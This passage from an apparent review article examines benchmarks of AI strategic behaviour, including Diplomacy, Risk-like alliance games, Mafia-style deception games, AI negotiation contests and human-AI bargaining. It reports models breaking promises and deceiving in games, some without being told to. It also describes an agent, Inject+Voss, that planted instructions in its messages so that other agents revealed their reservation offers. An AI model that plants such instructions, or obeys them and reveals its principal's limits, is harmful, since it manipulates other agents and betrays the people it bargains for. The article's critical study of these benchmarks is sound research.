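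Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit them most and break those, but a simpler explanation is that some of these betrayals were mistakes. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write a correct order, which the models were poor at. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. According to the prompt for summarizing the talks, the models also don't see the full conversation when they write their orders, so they may have had no record of some promises.

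These percentages also can't be compared with the 1.5% for people in the Cicero games, because that figure is a share of all messages, while Duffy and colleagues report a share of promises.

### Weak opponents and a well-known game

Each model in the benchmark faced six copies of the same small model, Devstral-Small. A player who finds a weakness in that model can use it against all six opponents. Better opponents might also join forces against a player who is close to winning. A high score therefore shows that a model can beat Devstral-Small, but the model may do less well against stronger or more varied opponents.

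If Devstral-Small obeys planted instructions as readily as Mistral-Small did in the persuasion experiment, a model could gain a great deal by sending them. Its score would then reflect a security flaw shared by its opponents rather than skill at building alliances. The experiment tested only Mistral-Small, which hadn't been told to resist such messages, so other models might be harder to manipulate.

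The opponents can also change how a model behaves. In one game, Kimi K2 played France and threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small. Italy did everything it asked, but Kimi K2 invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia, gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and was eliminated by the end of 1905. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that Kimi K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. But it was winning in the first game and under attack in the second, so it may have been responding to its position on the board. Replaying the same position against both opponents would separate these explanations.

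Games between strong models avoid the problem of six identical opponents. Every's 2025 article *AI Diplomacy*, which launched the project, describes games between seven leading models at a time. According to its subtitle, the most successful models learned to lie and betray the others. The benchmark gives little support for a general link between betrayal and success, since Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored nearly the same but had the highest and lowest rates of broken promises.

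Contamination is another concern, because enthusiasts have discussed Diplomacy in books, magazines and online forums for decades. A model may have learned which openings suit France or which neighbours make good allies. Duffy and colleagues argue that the game is too open-ended for a model to solve by memorizing it. This is plausible for whole games, because seven players moving at once soon reach positions that nobody has written about. But the researchers also suggest that models hold too often because their training data contain little Diplomacy strategy. If so, a model that had read more of it could score higher without being a better strategist in general.

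One way to test for this would be to change the map. Players have designed hundreds of variants of Diplomacy, some with new maps and others with new rules. Welfare Diplomacy, for example, rewards players for keeping fewer units than they could. On a map created after a model's training, advice about France and its neighbours would be little help, and the model would have to work out for itself which alliances it needed.

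## Alliances, influence and deception in other multi-player language games

Other language games let researchers study alliances more directly than Diplomacy, where the final score doesn't show what an alliance was worth or which ally gained from it. To use these games, though, researchers first need a way to score agreements that nobody enforces.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo play a game in which any two players can attack the third and take six coins. The attacker who proposed the plan gets the coins and can choose whether to share them. If no two players agree on a target, nobody gains or loses anything. Ann persuades Ben to attack Cleo and promises him half the coins.

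| What happens over two rounds | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann shares equally both times | +6 | +6 | −12 |
| Ann keeps the first six coins, then Ben and Cleo attack her and share equally | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Ann keeps all the coins both times, and Ben stays with her | +12 | 0 | −12 |

An observer can record whether Ann keeps her promises, whether the allies attack together, how much each gains compared with playing alone, and how they divide the gain. In the last row, the allies act together perfectly, but Ann breaks both promises and takes everything, so her total of 12 coins depends as much on Ben's patience as on her skill.

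How much a player gains from an alliance, compared with playing alone, depends on what the others would do. If nobody forms an alliance, Ann ends with nothing, so sharing with Ben gains her six coins. If Ann alone refuses to negotiate, Ben and Cleo can attack her twice, so the same alliance gains her 18.

Alliances in this game are also unstable. No matter how two attackers split six coins, at least one gets three or fewer, so the excluded player can offer that attacker four and still keep two. A long alliance may therefore mean only that the players overlooked better offers.

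### Cooperate to Compete

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) studied such alliances in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, most of which belong to one of four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to complete their objective wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, they can attack, place up to two troops on an opponent's territory as a favour, and open one private conversation of up to eight messages, but the game does not enforce any promises they make.

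The researchers ran 1,136 games with 16,859 conversations. In 82 games, a person played against three models, with 40 people from the researchers' university taking part. The researchers then repeated these games from the same starting positions, replacing the person first with a mix of six models and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

| | People | Mix of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
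| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Different opponents approached per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

People and Gemini won about equally often. Compared with the mix of models, people promised far fewer troops and made more counteroffers, while Gemini promised more troops and made fewer counteroffers. Hard bargaining is therefore not necessary for winning. Both people and Gemini were flexible, in that they approached more opponents and were readier to negotiate with players they also attacked.

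The difference between people and models in agreements kept was statistically significant only in the comparison with Gemini, not with the mix (p = 0.43). The paper's abstract nevertheless describes people as significantly less reliable partners than models.

O'Neill and colleagues then ran games from 162 starting positions, changing how one player in each game could negotiate or adding brief advice to its instructions. That player won 22.2% of games without any change, but only 12.3% when it couldn't negotiate and the others could. This suggests that negotiation is worth a great deal in this game. The Diplomacy benchmark lacked such a comparison. With advice to stay with one partner, the player won 16.7% of games, but the difference from 22.2% could be due to chance.

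Advice to bargain harder and advice to seek more troops from opponents each raised the models' win rate to 30.9%, and advice to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Four of the five changes had a statistically significant effect on their own, but none would pass a strict correction for testing five at once. If the improvements are real, the models already had skills that they weren't using, so their original win rate partly measured their propensity to use them.

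Researchers need more than one measure of honesty, because a player can mislead others in most conversations and still keep most of its agreements. With the advice to deceive, the share of conversations with deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. A language model judged deception from the players' private reasoning.

### Influence, transparency and adaptability

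*Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) analyzes records of 928 matches between eight models to find out which skills help players win. The matches used five games for two to five players: forming a coalition and dividing the proceeds, sharing a fishery that players can exhaust, agreeing on a schedule, surviving a shoot-out, and choosing the highest number that nobody else picks. In each round, players talk in pairs, privately predict one another's actions, and then act. Removing the conversations made the differences between models much smaller.

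The researchers tested how well they could predict which of two players would score higher. They report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Elo ratings alone reached 0.67. Seven measures of how the players behaved in the match reached 0.75, or 0.82 when their weights could vary between games. These tests used matches involving models that the researchers had left out when fitting the weights, so the measures weren't simply identifying the strongest models.

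Influence and transparency were the most informative measures. Influence is how much a player's messages changed the others' reasoning and actions, as rated by a language model. Transparency is how accurately the others predicted the player. Adaptability, or how well a player learned from earlier rounds, came next. Predicting others accurately and planning deeply were the least informative. Shoresh and colleagues suggest that players do better by talking, influencing events and adapting than by overthinking.

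However, the measures come from the same matches as the results, so they explain wins after the fact rather than forecast them. Players who agree on a coalition become easier to predict and also earn points, so transparency may be a sign that a player has made a deal rather than a cause of its success.

The measures also overlap. In a two-player match, a player's transparency is how accurately its opponent predicts it, so the more transparent player is always the worse predictor. Two-player matches therefore can't show that transparency matters more than predicting others, and only the larger matches can separate the two. Influence has the same problem, because one player's influence is the other's susceptibility to influence.

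The ratings of influence, planning and adaptability are rough, too. A second language model gave exactly the same rating on the 0-to-3 scale only slightly more than half the time, and the researchers haven't yet checked the ratings against human judgments. The low value of planning may also be specific to these games, since planning was associated with higher winnings in GENSTRAT's more complicated card games.

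### Earlier tests of cooperation

Standard Diplomacy makes cooperation hard to measure because every supply centre one player gains is one that others can't have. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the payoffs so that everyone can gain. Each winter, players earn one point for every centre they control beyond the number of their military units. A country with five centres and two units earns three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and players try to maximize their own points rather than conquer the map.

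All the players do well if they divide the centres and disarm, but a disarmed country is easy to attack. The researchers proved that, on a simplified map, mutual disarmament can be an equilibrium if the other players punish anyone who attacks. They measure cooperation mainly by the geometric mean of the players' yearly points. With two players, a division of 4 and 4 scores 4, while 7 and 1 scores only about 2.6, although the total is the same.

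When copies of the same model played together, GPT-4 scored highest, while many models did no better than random play. The researchers then added a player that behaved like GPT-4 until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed, after which a program trained for conquest took over. One such player was enough to exploit the others, which kept attributing peaceful motives to it after it had attacked. GPT-4's high score thus came partly from playing with trusting copies of itself. Each condition had only five games, so the exact scores are uncertain.

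*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning puzzles, board games, the cooperative card game Hanabi and Diplomacy. OpenAI's o1 solved 58.6% of the puzzles, more than any other model in the main comparison. But all the models lost every game of Connect Four and chess to specialised programs. In Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, the models' scores were lower than those in at least three quarters of human games.

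In the four-agent version of Diplomacy, o1 ended with 17 centres without negotiation but only 10 with it, even though negotiation raised the success rate of its moves from 70% to 85% and that of its attacks from 44% to 83%. Yao and colleagues suggest that social interaction disrupted o1's planning, but the higher success rates fit this explanation poorly. Perhaps the other players used negotiation to unite against it. They accepted 67% of o1's proposals, the highest rate of any model, and almost all of its proposals offered something to both sides. So o1 was good at getting agreement but may have gained little from the deals.

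*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia contest, which focused on how models behave with unfamiliar partners, as neither earlier test did. Twenty-five teams wrote software around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, without knowing the final scenarios or partners. The scenarios included haggling over fruit, organizing a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages.

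In the "resident" tests, most players were copies of the team's agent and a few were strangers. In the "visitor" tests, most were strangers, and the agent had to recognize their habits and fit in. On a scale from 0 (the theoretical worst result) to 1 (the best), the average score was 0.426. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Persuasion, negotiation and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them.

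Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so they may have tailored their software too closely to them. Because every team used the same model, the contest mainly compared the software each team built around it.

Newer models appear to do better with a mix of partners. In Cooperate to Compete, the three strongest models performed about as well as people against varied opponents, but the game differs too much from the Concordia scenarios to measure how much models have improved from one to the other.

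Newer models are also less uniformly trusting than those in Welfare Diplomacy. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) placed four different models in a game with four rooms, three with food and one "death room" that takes away a point. Only one player knows which room is dangerous. The others often questioned an honest warning, and those who questioned it entered the death room twice as often as those who didn't, so distrust can do as much harm as gullibility.

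### Skilled liars or gullible listeners

In hidden-role games such as Mafia, a few players secretly work against the rest and win if the others fail to identify them. Their win rate is an unreliable measure of their skill at deception, since they might also win because the others are gullible.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) separated these explanations with a small version of Mafia. After one player is eliminated, three remain: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who doesn't know the others' roles. They talk for two rounds and then vote. The detective and the mafioso normally vote against each other, so the villager decides the result.

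The researchers model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v the villager's ability to tell them apart. Suppose the mafioso is weaker than the detective, with m − d = −1. Against an attentive villager with v = 2, the mafioso wins 12% of games. Against a villager with v = 0.1, who votes almost at random, the same mafioso wins 48%.

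Real models differed almost as much. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in 85.7% of games and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 50.6%, close to chance. The detective's play also matters. In 69.9% of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, so a mafioso could win without having to answer an accusation. A high win rate alone is therefore poor evidence of skill at deception.

Comparing many combinations of models lets researchers estimate the three abilities separately. The formula predicted the results of combinations left out of the fitting with a squared error 76.6% lower than always guessing one half. But the researchers tested only 140 of the 1,000 possible combinations, all with the same model in at least two roles. The formula also assumes that the best liar against one attentive villager is the best against all of them. This would be wrong if, for example, some villagers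 fall for confident denials and others for friendliness.

Results from newer models still don't show why a model wins. In *QUACK* (2026), which uses a similar game, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 32.2% of its games as the impostor and Claude Opus 4.7 won only 13.3%. The gap could reflect a difference in skill or in willingness to deceive. A model can also win often despite poor reasoning. GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games on the honest side, although 16.4% of its claims about who was where were false.

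*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared deception in won and lost games of Among Us. Vague or misleading statements made up 93.4% of the deception in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones. Falsehoods made up 1.7% in winning games and 2.3% in losing ones. The type of deception therefore does little to explain who won, though statements of the same type can differ in how convincing they are.

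Counting deceptive acts doesn't measure skill either. In Four Bridges, one player knows which room is dangerous. The share of games in which that player deceived the others ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Nobody had told the models to deceive, so these rates reflect their propensity to do so. The rates also depend on a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent about the danger. When Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew which room was dangerous, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models.

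*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, found that GPT-5.4 agents with fully aligned goals deceived one another in 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents. Aligned agents seem to have less to gain from deception, so some of what researchers count as deception may not be strategic.

A better test of deception would have each model try to mislead the same varied set of listeners, including people, while the honest players follow a fixed script. The listeners should also hear true statements, because those who believe everything or nothing would reveal little about a liar's skill.

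## Negotiations between AI agents

A negotiation between two agents is easier to score than a lie or an alliance, because it ends either in a deal with definite terms, such as a price, or in no deal. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* gives this as one reason why bargaining suits tests of strategic capability. The agents still talk freely and have to form beliefs about each other from incomplete information.

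### How to score a negotiation

Suppose the seller of a used chair has a reservation value of $60 and the buyer has a reservation value of $100. The $40 difference is the surplus, which they can share only if they agree on a price. At $72, the seller gets $12, or 30% of the surplus, and the buyer gets the other 70%. At $55, the seller would be worse off than with no deal, so a model that sells at that price has failed at the most basic part of the task.

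An agent's average share of the surplus depends on how the tester treats failed negotiations. Suppose a firm seller holds out for $92 and gets a deal half the time, while a flexible seller settles for $80 and gets a deal nine times out of ten. If only completed deals count, the firm seller averages 80% of the surplus and the flexible one 50%. If failures count as zero, the flexible seller ranks higher, with 45% to the firm seller's 40%.

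When there are several issues, the two sides can also make the surplus larger. For example, an employer and a job candidate might negotiate over salary and remote work. If the salary goes from the lowest option to the highest, the candidate gains 30 points and the employer loses 70. If the job goes from no remote work to fully remote, the candidate gains 70 and the employer loses 30.

| Contract | Candidate | Employer | Total |
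|---|---|---|---|
| Middle salary, half the week remote | 15 + 35 = 50 | 35 + 15 = 50 | 100 |
| Lowest salary, fully remote | 0 + 70 = 70 | 70 + 0 = 70 | 140 |
| Highest salary, no remote work | 30 + 0 = 30 | 0 + 30 = 30 | 60 |

When two sides negotiate salary and remote work, splitting the difference on both issues gives each side 50 points, but trading one for the other gives each side 70. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade logrolling, and they measure the value created by adding up both sides' points. To find the trade, the two sides have to discover that their priorities differ.

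Testers may also ask how satisfied the counterpart was. A supplier who feels cheated may refuse the next deal, and testers couldn't tell that from the terms of the first one.

### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) used all these measures in a competition between AI agents. Each entrant wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate, without knowing all the scenarios in advance. In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In both rounds, each pair of agents negotiated every scenario twice, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

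In the price negotiations, an agent's score was the difference between the agreed price and its best alternative, such as a store's price for the same item. If there was no deal, the score was zero. In the contract negotiations, agents could earn up to 3,500 points and received 500 if they failed to agree. The researchers also counted messages and had each agent rate its satisfaction on a standard questionnaire. In a separate check, a model's ratings of 228 negotiations had a correlation of 0.58 with the human participants' ratings.

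A language model scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). A prompt can score high or low on both. The scores agreed fairly well with one researcher's ratings of a fifth of the prompts. The table shows how much an agent's result changed, on average, with a 50-point increase in either score. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

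| Negotiation | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6* | −$6* | −$1 | +$0.50 |
| Chair | +$3* | −$1 | +$3* | +$4* |
| Employment | +112 points* | −33 points* | +26 points | +28 points* |
| Rental | +226 points* | −90 points* | −17 points | +10 points |

Warm agents usually accepted slightly worse terms but earned more overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents claimed more in deals over the chair and the employment contract, but not measurably more in the other two scenarios. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

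These effects are small. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in agents' earnings between individual negotiations. Entrants also chose how warm to make their prompts, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. The figures that count only completed deals are even harder to interpret, because cold agents may reach deals mostly with counterparts that give in easily. Entrants who took part in both rounds made their second prompts less warm and more dominant on average, even though warmth was associated with higher earnings in the first round.

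Vaccaro and colleagues interpret the large differences in value created as evidence that some agents were much better at finding trades. But deal rates alone can account for these differences. When two agents agreed on an employment contract, they created about 4,300 points between them, with a standard deviation of only about 87. When they failed, they received 1,000. The agents' deal rates ranged from 44% to 84%, which would give averages of

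0.44 × 4,300 + 0.56 × 1,000 ≈ 2,450 and 0.84 × 4,300 + 0.16 × 1,000 ≈ 3,770.

The actual averages ranged from 2,457 to 3,772. The same calculation works for the rental contract. Satisfaction follows a similar pattern because counterparts gave nearly identical ratings after almost any deal. Value created and satisfaction in this competition therefore mostly reflect the deal rate, and the results provide little evidence about which prompts help an agent find a trade.

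### Winning through another agent's weakness

According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the overall winner was an agent called NegoMate. Its prompt required it to prepare before every negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. It also had to hide this reasoning from its counterpart. NegoMate earned the most points in the contract negotiations and had the second-highest satisfaction ratings.

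Another agent, Inject+Voss, was among the best at claiming value. It planted an instruction in its messages that tricked other agents into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. When a counterpart then proposed something worse, Inject+Voss used a technique from a popular negotiation book to push for better terms. It ranked near the bottom for satisfaction, which lowered its overall result.

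Finding out the other side's limit is a normal aim in a negotiation, and a definition of strategic capability based on results doesn't exclude using a trick to do it. A company whose agent will deal with similar agents would want to know that the trick works. But its success is weak evidence of general negotiating skill, because all 196 opponents ran on the same model and shared its weakness, like the six copies of Devstral-Small in the Diplomacy benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues note that such tactics wouldn't work on people. The model's developer might also fix the weakness, leaving the agent with only its ordinary bargaining technique.

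Rerunning the negotiations against models that resist planted instructions would show how well that technique works on its own. Resistance is also worth testing separately, because an agent that reveals the worst offer it would accept will get poor terms however well it otherwise bargains.

Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the competition ranked prompts rather than models, much as the Concordia contest ranked the software around a single model. The organizers told the agents to pretend they had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice. This made it easier to attribute differences to the prompts, but the results don't show how well GPT-4o-mini negotiates by default. Other tests compare models, including *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which is based on scenarios from an MBA negotiation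 course.

The agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations. Warmth might help more in repeated negotiations because it creates goodwill, or less because counterparts learn to take advantage of it.

### Treating each model as a strategy

A model's average score in a tournament depends on who else takes part. A firm negotiator does well among flexible ones and badly among others like itself. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues addressed this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* with a *meta-game*, in which each player decides only which model to send into the negotiation. Nash averaging, the rating method described earlier, uses a similar game between two managers, but in that game one manager's gain is always the other's loss.

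Suppose there are two models, Firm and Flexible, which negotiate over 10 points.

| Your model | Your payoff against Firm | Your payoff against Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 | 7 |
| Flexible | 3 | 5 |

If everyone chooses Flexible, a player can gain 2 points by switching to Firm. If everyone chooses Firm, nobody reaches a deal, and a player can gain 3 points by switching to Flexible. There is an equilibrium in which both players choose Firm 40% of the time. Firm then earns 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points on average, and Flexible earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, so neither player gains by switching.

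Researchers can judge other models against this equilibrium. Suppose a third model, Timid, would earn 2 points against Firm and 4 against Flexible. Against the equilibrium mix, it would average 3.2 points, so its *regret* is 1 point, the amount by which it earns less than the best choice would. The two players' combined payoff, or *welfare*, is 8.4 points in equilibrium, compared with 10 if both used Flexible.

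Smithline and colleagues had models divide items that each side valued differently, and also measured whether the divisions were *envy-free*, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's share. *The Price of Thought*, by Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, gives an example of such a negotiation, over a book, two hats and two balls. One player values a ball at 4, a hat at 1 and the book at nothing. The other values the book at 6 and every other item at 1. The first takes both balls and a hat, worth 9 to it, and the second takes the book and a hat, worth 7 to it. The other's share would be worth 1 to the first player and 3 to the second, so neither envies the other.

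The meta-game included nine language model variants, as well as simple programs and agents trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. A test that included only language models might have missed these weaknesses, which is a good reason to add simple, rigid opponents. More detailed strategic advice in the prompts reduced the models' obvious mistakes.

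The equilibrium still depends on which models are available, and adding one can change every other model's regret. The named winners are all old models now, so the method is more useful than the ranking. *CoopEval* (2026) applies the same idea to social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

### When one agent is more capable

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Princeton studied what happens when a stronger model negotiates with a weaker one. They ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided which shared projects to fund. They measured general capability by LMArena rating, and also varied how much the models could reason, how many agents took part and how far their interests conflicted.

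More capable models created more value in total, but they also took more from weaker counterparts. The job negotiation above shows how a more capable agent can raise the total and still leave the other side worse off. Two weak negotiators might split the difference and get 50 points each. A stronger candidate might notice the trade, get fully remote work and still insist on the middle salary. The total would rise from 100 to 120, but the candidate would get 85 and the employer's score would fall from 50 to 35.

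Researchers need a standard of fairness to decide when a share is unfairly large. For negotiations over items and treaties, the thesis version of the study, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used the *Nash bargaining solution*, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In the job example, if both sides get zero points without a deal, the solution is 70 points each, because 70 × 70 = 4,900 is the highest possible product. The candidate with 85 points has 15 more than this fair share.

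For shared projects, the thesis used *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which people pay in proportion to how much they value a little more of the project. If one of two neighbours values extra street lighting twice as much as the other, she pays two thirds of the cost.

The two versions differ on which games protect weaker agents. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in the games about items and treaties, while the main difficulty with shared projects was coordinating when money was scarce. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that treaty bargaining was less affected by gaps in capability than the other two games. Until other researchers repeat the experiments, any ranking of the games is less certain than the general finding that stronger models gain at weaker ones' expense.

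### What extended reasoning adds and costs

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Hakimov and colleagues tested how this affects negotiation by running models with reasoning on and off in three games. The players divided items, rearranged objects on two grids until the grids matched, or chose what to keep on a sinking hot-air balloon. In each game, a model played with a copy of itself. The table gives the average scores out of 100 in English.

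| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 89.9 |
| Claude 4 | 66.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 19.4 | 78.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.5 | 10.2 |

Reasoning helped the stronger models a great deal, but it was expensive. The researchers report that it improved GPT-5's performance by 31.4% across English, German and Italian and raised its cost by nearly 400%. The 31.4% is apparently in percentage points, since GPT-5's English score rose by 32.7 points. Llama did much worse with reasoning, but its reasoning version was a separately trained model, so the training may have caused the drop.

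The gains also varied between games. Claude's score rose from 26.2 to 83.8 in the balloon game but by only about 4 points in each of the others.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with negotiation. The score multiplies the percentage of games finished within the rules by the quality of the results. A model that finishes 60% of its games with an average quality of 80 scores 48. In games where players divide items, a model that breaks the rules doesn't get a second chance, so reasoning could raise its score just by helping it follow instructions.

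The quality measures also reward good results for both players together. Even when each player tries to maximize its own points in dividing the items, the score depends on whether one player could have gained more without hurting the other. This tests whether models can create value, but not whether reasoning helps a model claim more from a different opponent. Zhang and colleagues tested models against one another and found that a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably improve bargaining results. The two findings are compatible, because reasoning may help two cooperative agents find a good deal without giving either an advantage over the other.

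Understanding the counterpart doesn't guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents received information about the other side's preferences and described them accurately early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably improve their results. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the best action once it knew its opponent's belief. This may be because the opponent's belief in hide-and-seek directly determines the best action, while a negotiator has to turn what it knows into a series of offers and concessions.

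*LLM Rationalis?* found a related weakness in four leading models. They kept making offers at one extreme of the range where a deal was possible, no matter how strong their bargaining position was. A seller with this habit could claim a large share from a buyer with no alternative, but it would demand about as much from a buyer who had a better offer elsewhere.

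## AI agents negotiating with people

The planted instruction that worked in the MIT competition would fail against a person, but people have their own weaknesses and strengths. Companies already use AI to negotiate with people. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS.

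Suppose a car dealer wants to know how well a model would sell used cars to the public, and tests it on volunteers. The ecological validity of the test depends on six things:

- **Stakes.** Volunteers with play money may agree to a high price just to finish.
- **Experience.** A novice may accept the opening offer, while someone who buys cars every month wouldn't.
- **Disclosure.** People who know they face an AI may offer less, or try tricks they wouldn't try on a salesperson.
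- **Future relationship.** A customer who might come back can punish a lie, but a volunteer in a single session can't.
- **Freedom to leave.** A buyer who can go to another dealer doesn't have to accept bad terms.
- **Unscripted issues.** Real buyers ask for things nobody listed in advance, such as new tyres or a later delivery.

An experiment that lacks one of these features can still be informative, but its result applies to real sales only if the missing feature wouldn't have changed it.

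### MBA students against GPT-5

For their PieArena benchmark, Zhu and colleagues had students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In the first exercise, each student sold a property to the model, and price was the only issue. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus. In half the sessions, GPT-5 had extra software for planning and for tracking the negotiation. It took significantly more than the students both with this software (p < 0.0001) and without it (p = 0.019).

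However, the students played only sellers, so there were no student buyers for comparison. If the scenario favours buyers, a human buyer might also have taken 60%.

In the second exercise, students and GPT-5 negotiated several terms of a job, with the roles of recruiter and candidate assigned at random. The students had just been coached on how to trade one issue for another, and GPT-5 had the planning software. Over 40 sessions, the students took 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly more than the model's share (p = 0.27). The p-value implies a rough 95% interval of 47% to 61% for the students' share, so they may have been clearly better than GPT-5 or slightly worse.

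The students received course credit, feedback and a chance to win money in a lottery, so they had some reason to try. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which students with this much training did about as well as professional negotiators.

The researchers also compared how much value people and models create in another job negotiation. On average, 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the highest possible total. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96.0% without the planning software, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved 80.0%. But two copies of a model may find a trade easily because they reason alike, so these figures don't show how much value either model would create with a person.

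The exercises were also one-off deals, which can reward behaviour that a longer relationship would punish. In PieArena's negotiations between models, a model tended to get more of the surplus the more it lied relative to its counterpart (1.9 percentage points per standard deviation), and less the better its relative reputation (1.8 points per standard deviation). These effects are small, and a language model judged both lying and reputation.

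### How people treat an AI counterpart

Fu and colleagues studied bargaining with and without an AI in a laboratory in Osaka. Two players divide 100 points. Player 1 makes an offer, Player 2 can reject it and make a counteroffer, and Player 1 can reject that and make a final offer. If Player 2 rejects the final offer, both get nothing. With each delay, Player 1's points lose 40% of their value and Player 2's lose 60%.

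If both players care only about money, backward induction gives the solution. At the last stage, Player 1 can keep practically everything, which is worth 0.6² × 100 = 36 points after two delays. At the second stage, Player 2 has to offer 60 points, because 0.6 × 60 = 36. That leaves Player 2 with 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. So Player 1 needs to offer only 16 points at the start. In earlier experiments, people did not closely follow such predictions, apparently in part because they care about fairness.

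In a negotiation experiment by Fu and colleagues, participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and earned 40 yen per point in one randomly chosen round. They faced another person, a GPT-based agent, or a GPT-based agent whose earnings could affect another participant's payment. People offered more to other people than to the AI. When the AI's earnings could benefit a person, offers to it did not change significantly, but people were more willing to accept its unfair offers and reached agreements earlier.

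The GPT-based agent in this experiment may have bargained differently from a person, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of disclosure. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated it by using only human players. They put 2,234 people in groups of three and labelled each player "Human" or "AI" on the other players' screens, but not on the player's own. Players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points by moving around a grid of possible divisions, and any two could reach a deal without the third. Each group played ten rounds, one of which determined the players' bonuses.

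In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled "Human". A statistical model estimated the gap at £0.150 (95% interval £0.112 to £0.188). "AI" players were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for "Human" players, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. Opening offers to "AI" players were 0.73 points lower (0.61 to 0.85). The earnings gap showed no clear change over the ten rounds.

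Describing the AI as a person's delegate made little difference. The gap was £0.148 with this description and £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as an independent agent. This is consistent with the Osaka results, where having a human beneficiary affected which offers people accepted but not what they offered. However, the estimate from Godazgar and colleagues is imprecise enough that the description could have closed about half the gap.

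The labels changed how much players earned without changing their skill. A test that hides the AI's identity may therefore overstate what the model would earn if its counterparts knew it was an AI. But the size of the penalty probably depends on the setting. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models playing suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. The models obtained higher prices only when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and both sides could make only structured offers.

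### Comparing concessions

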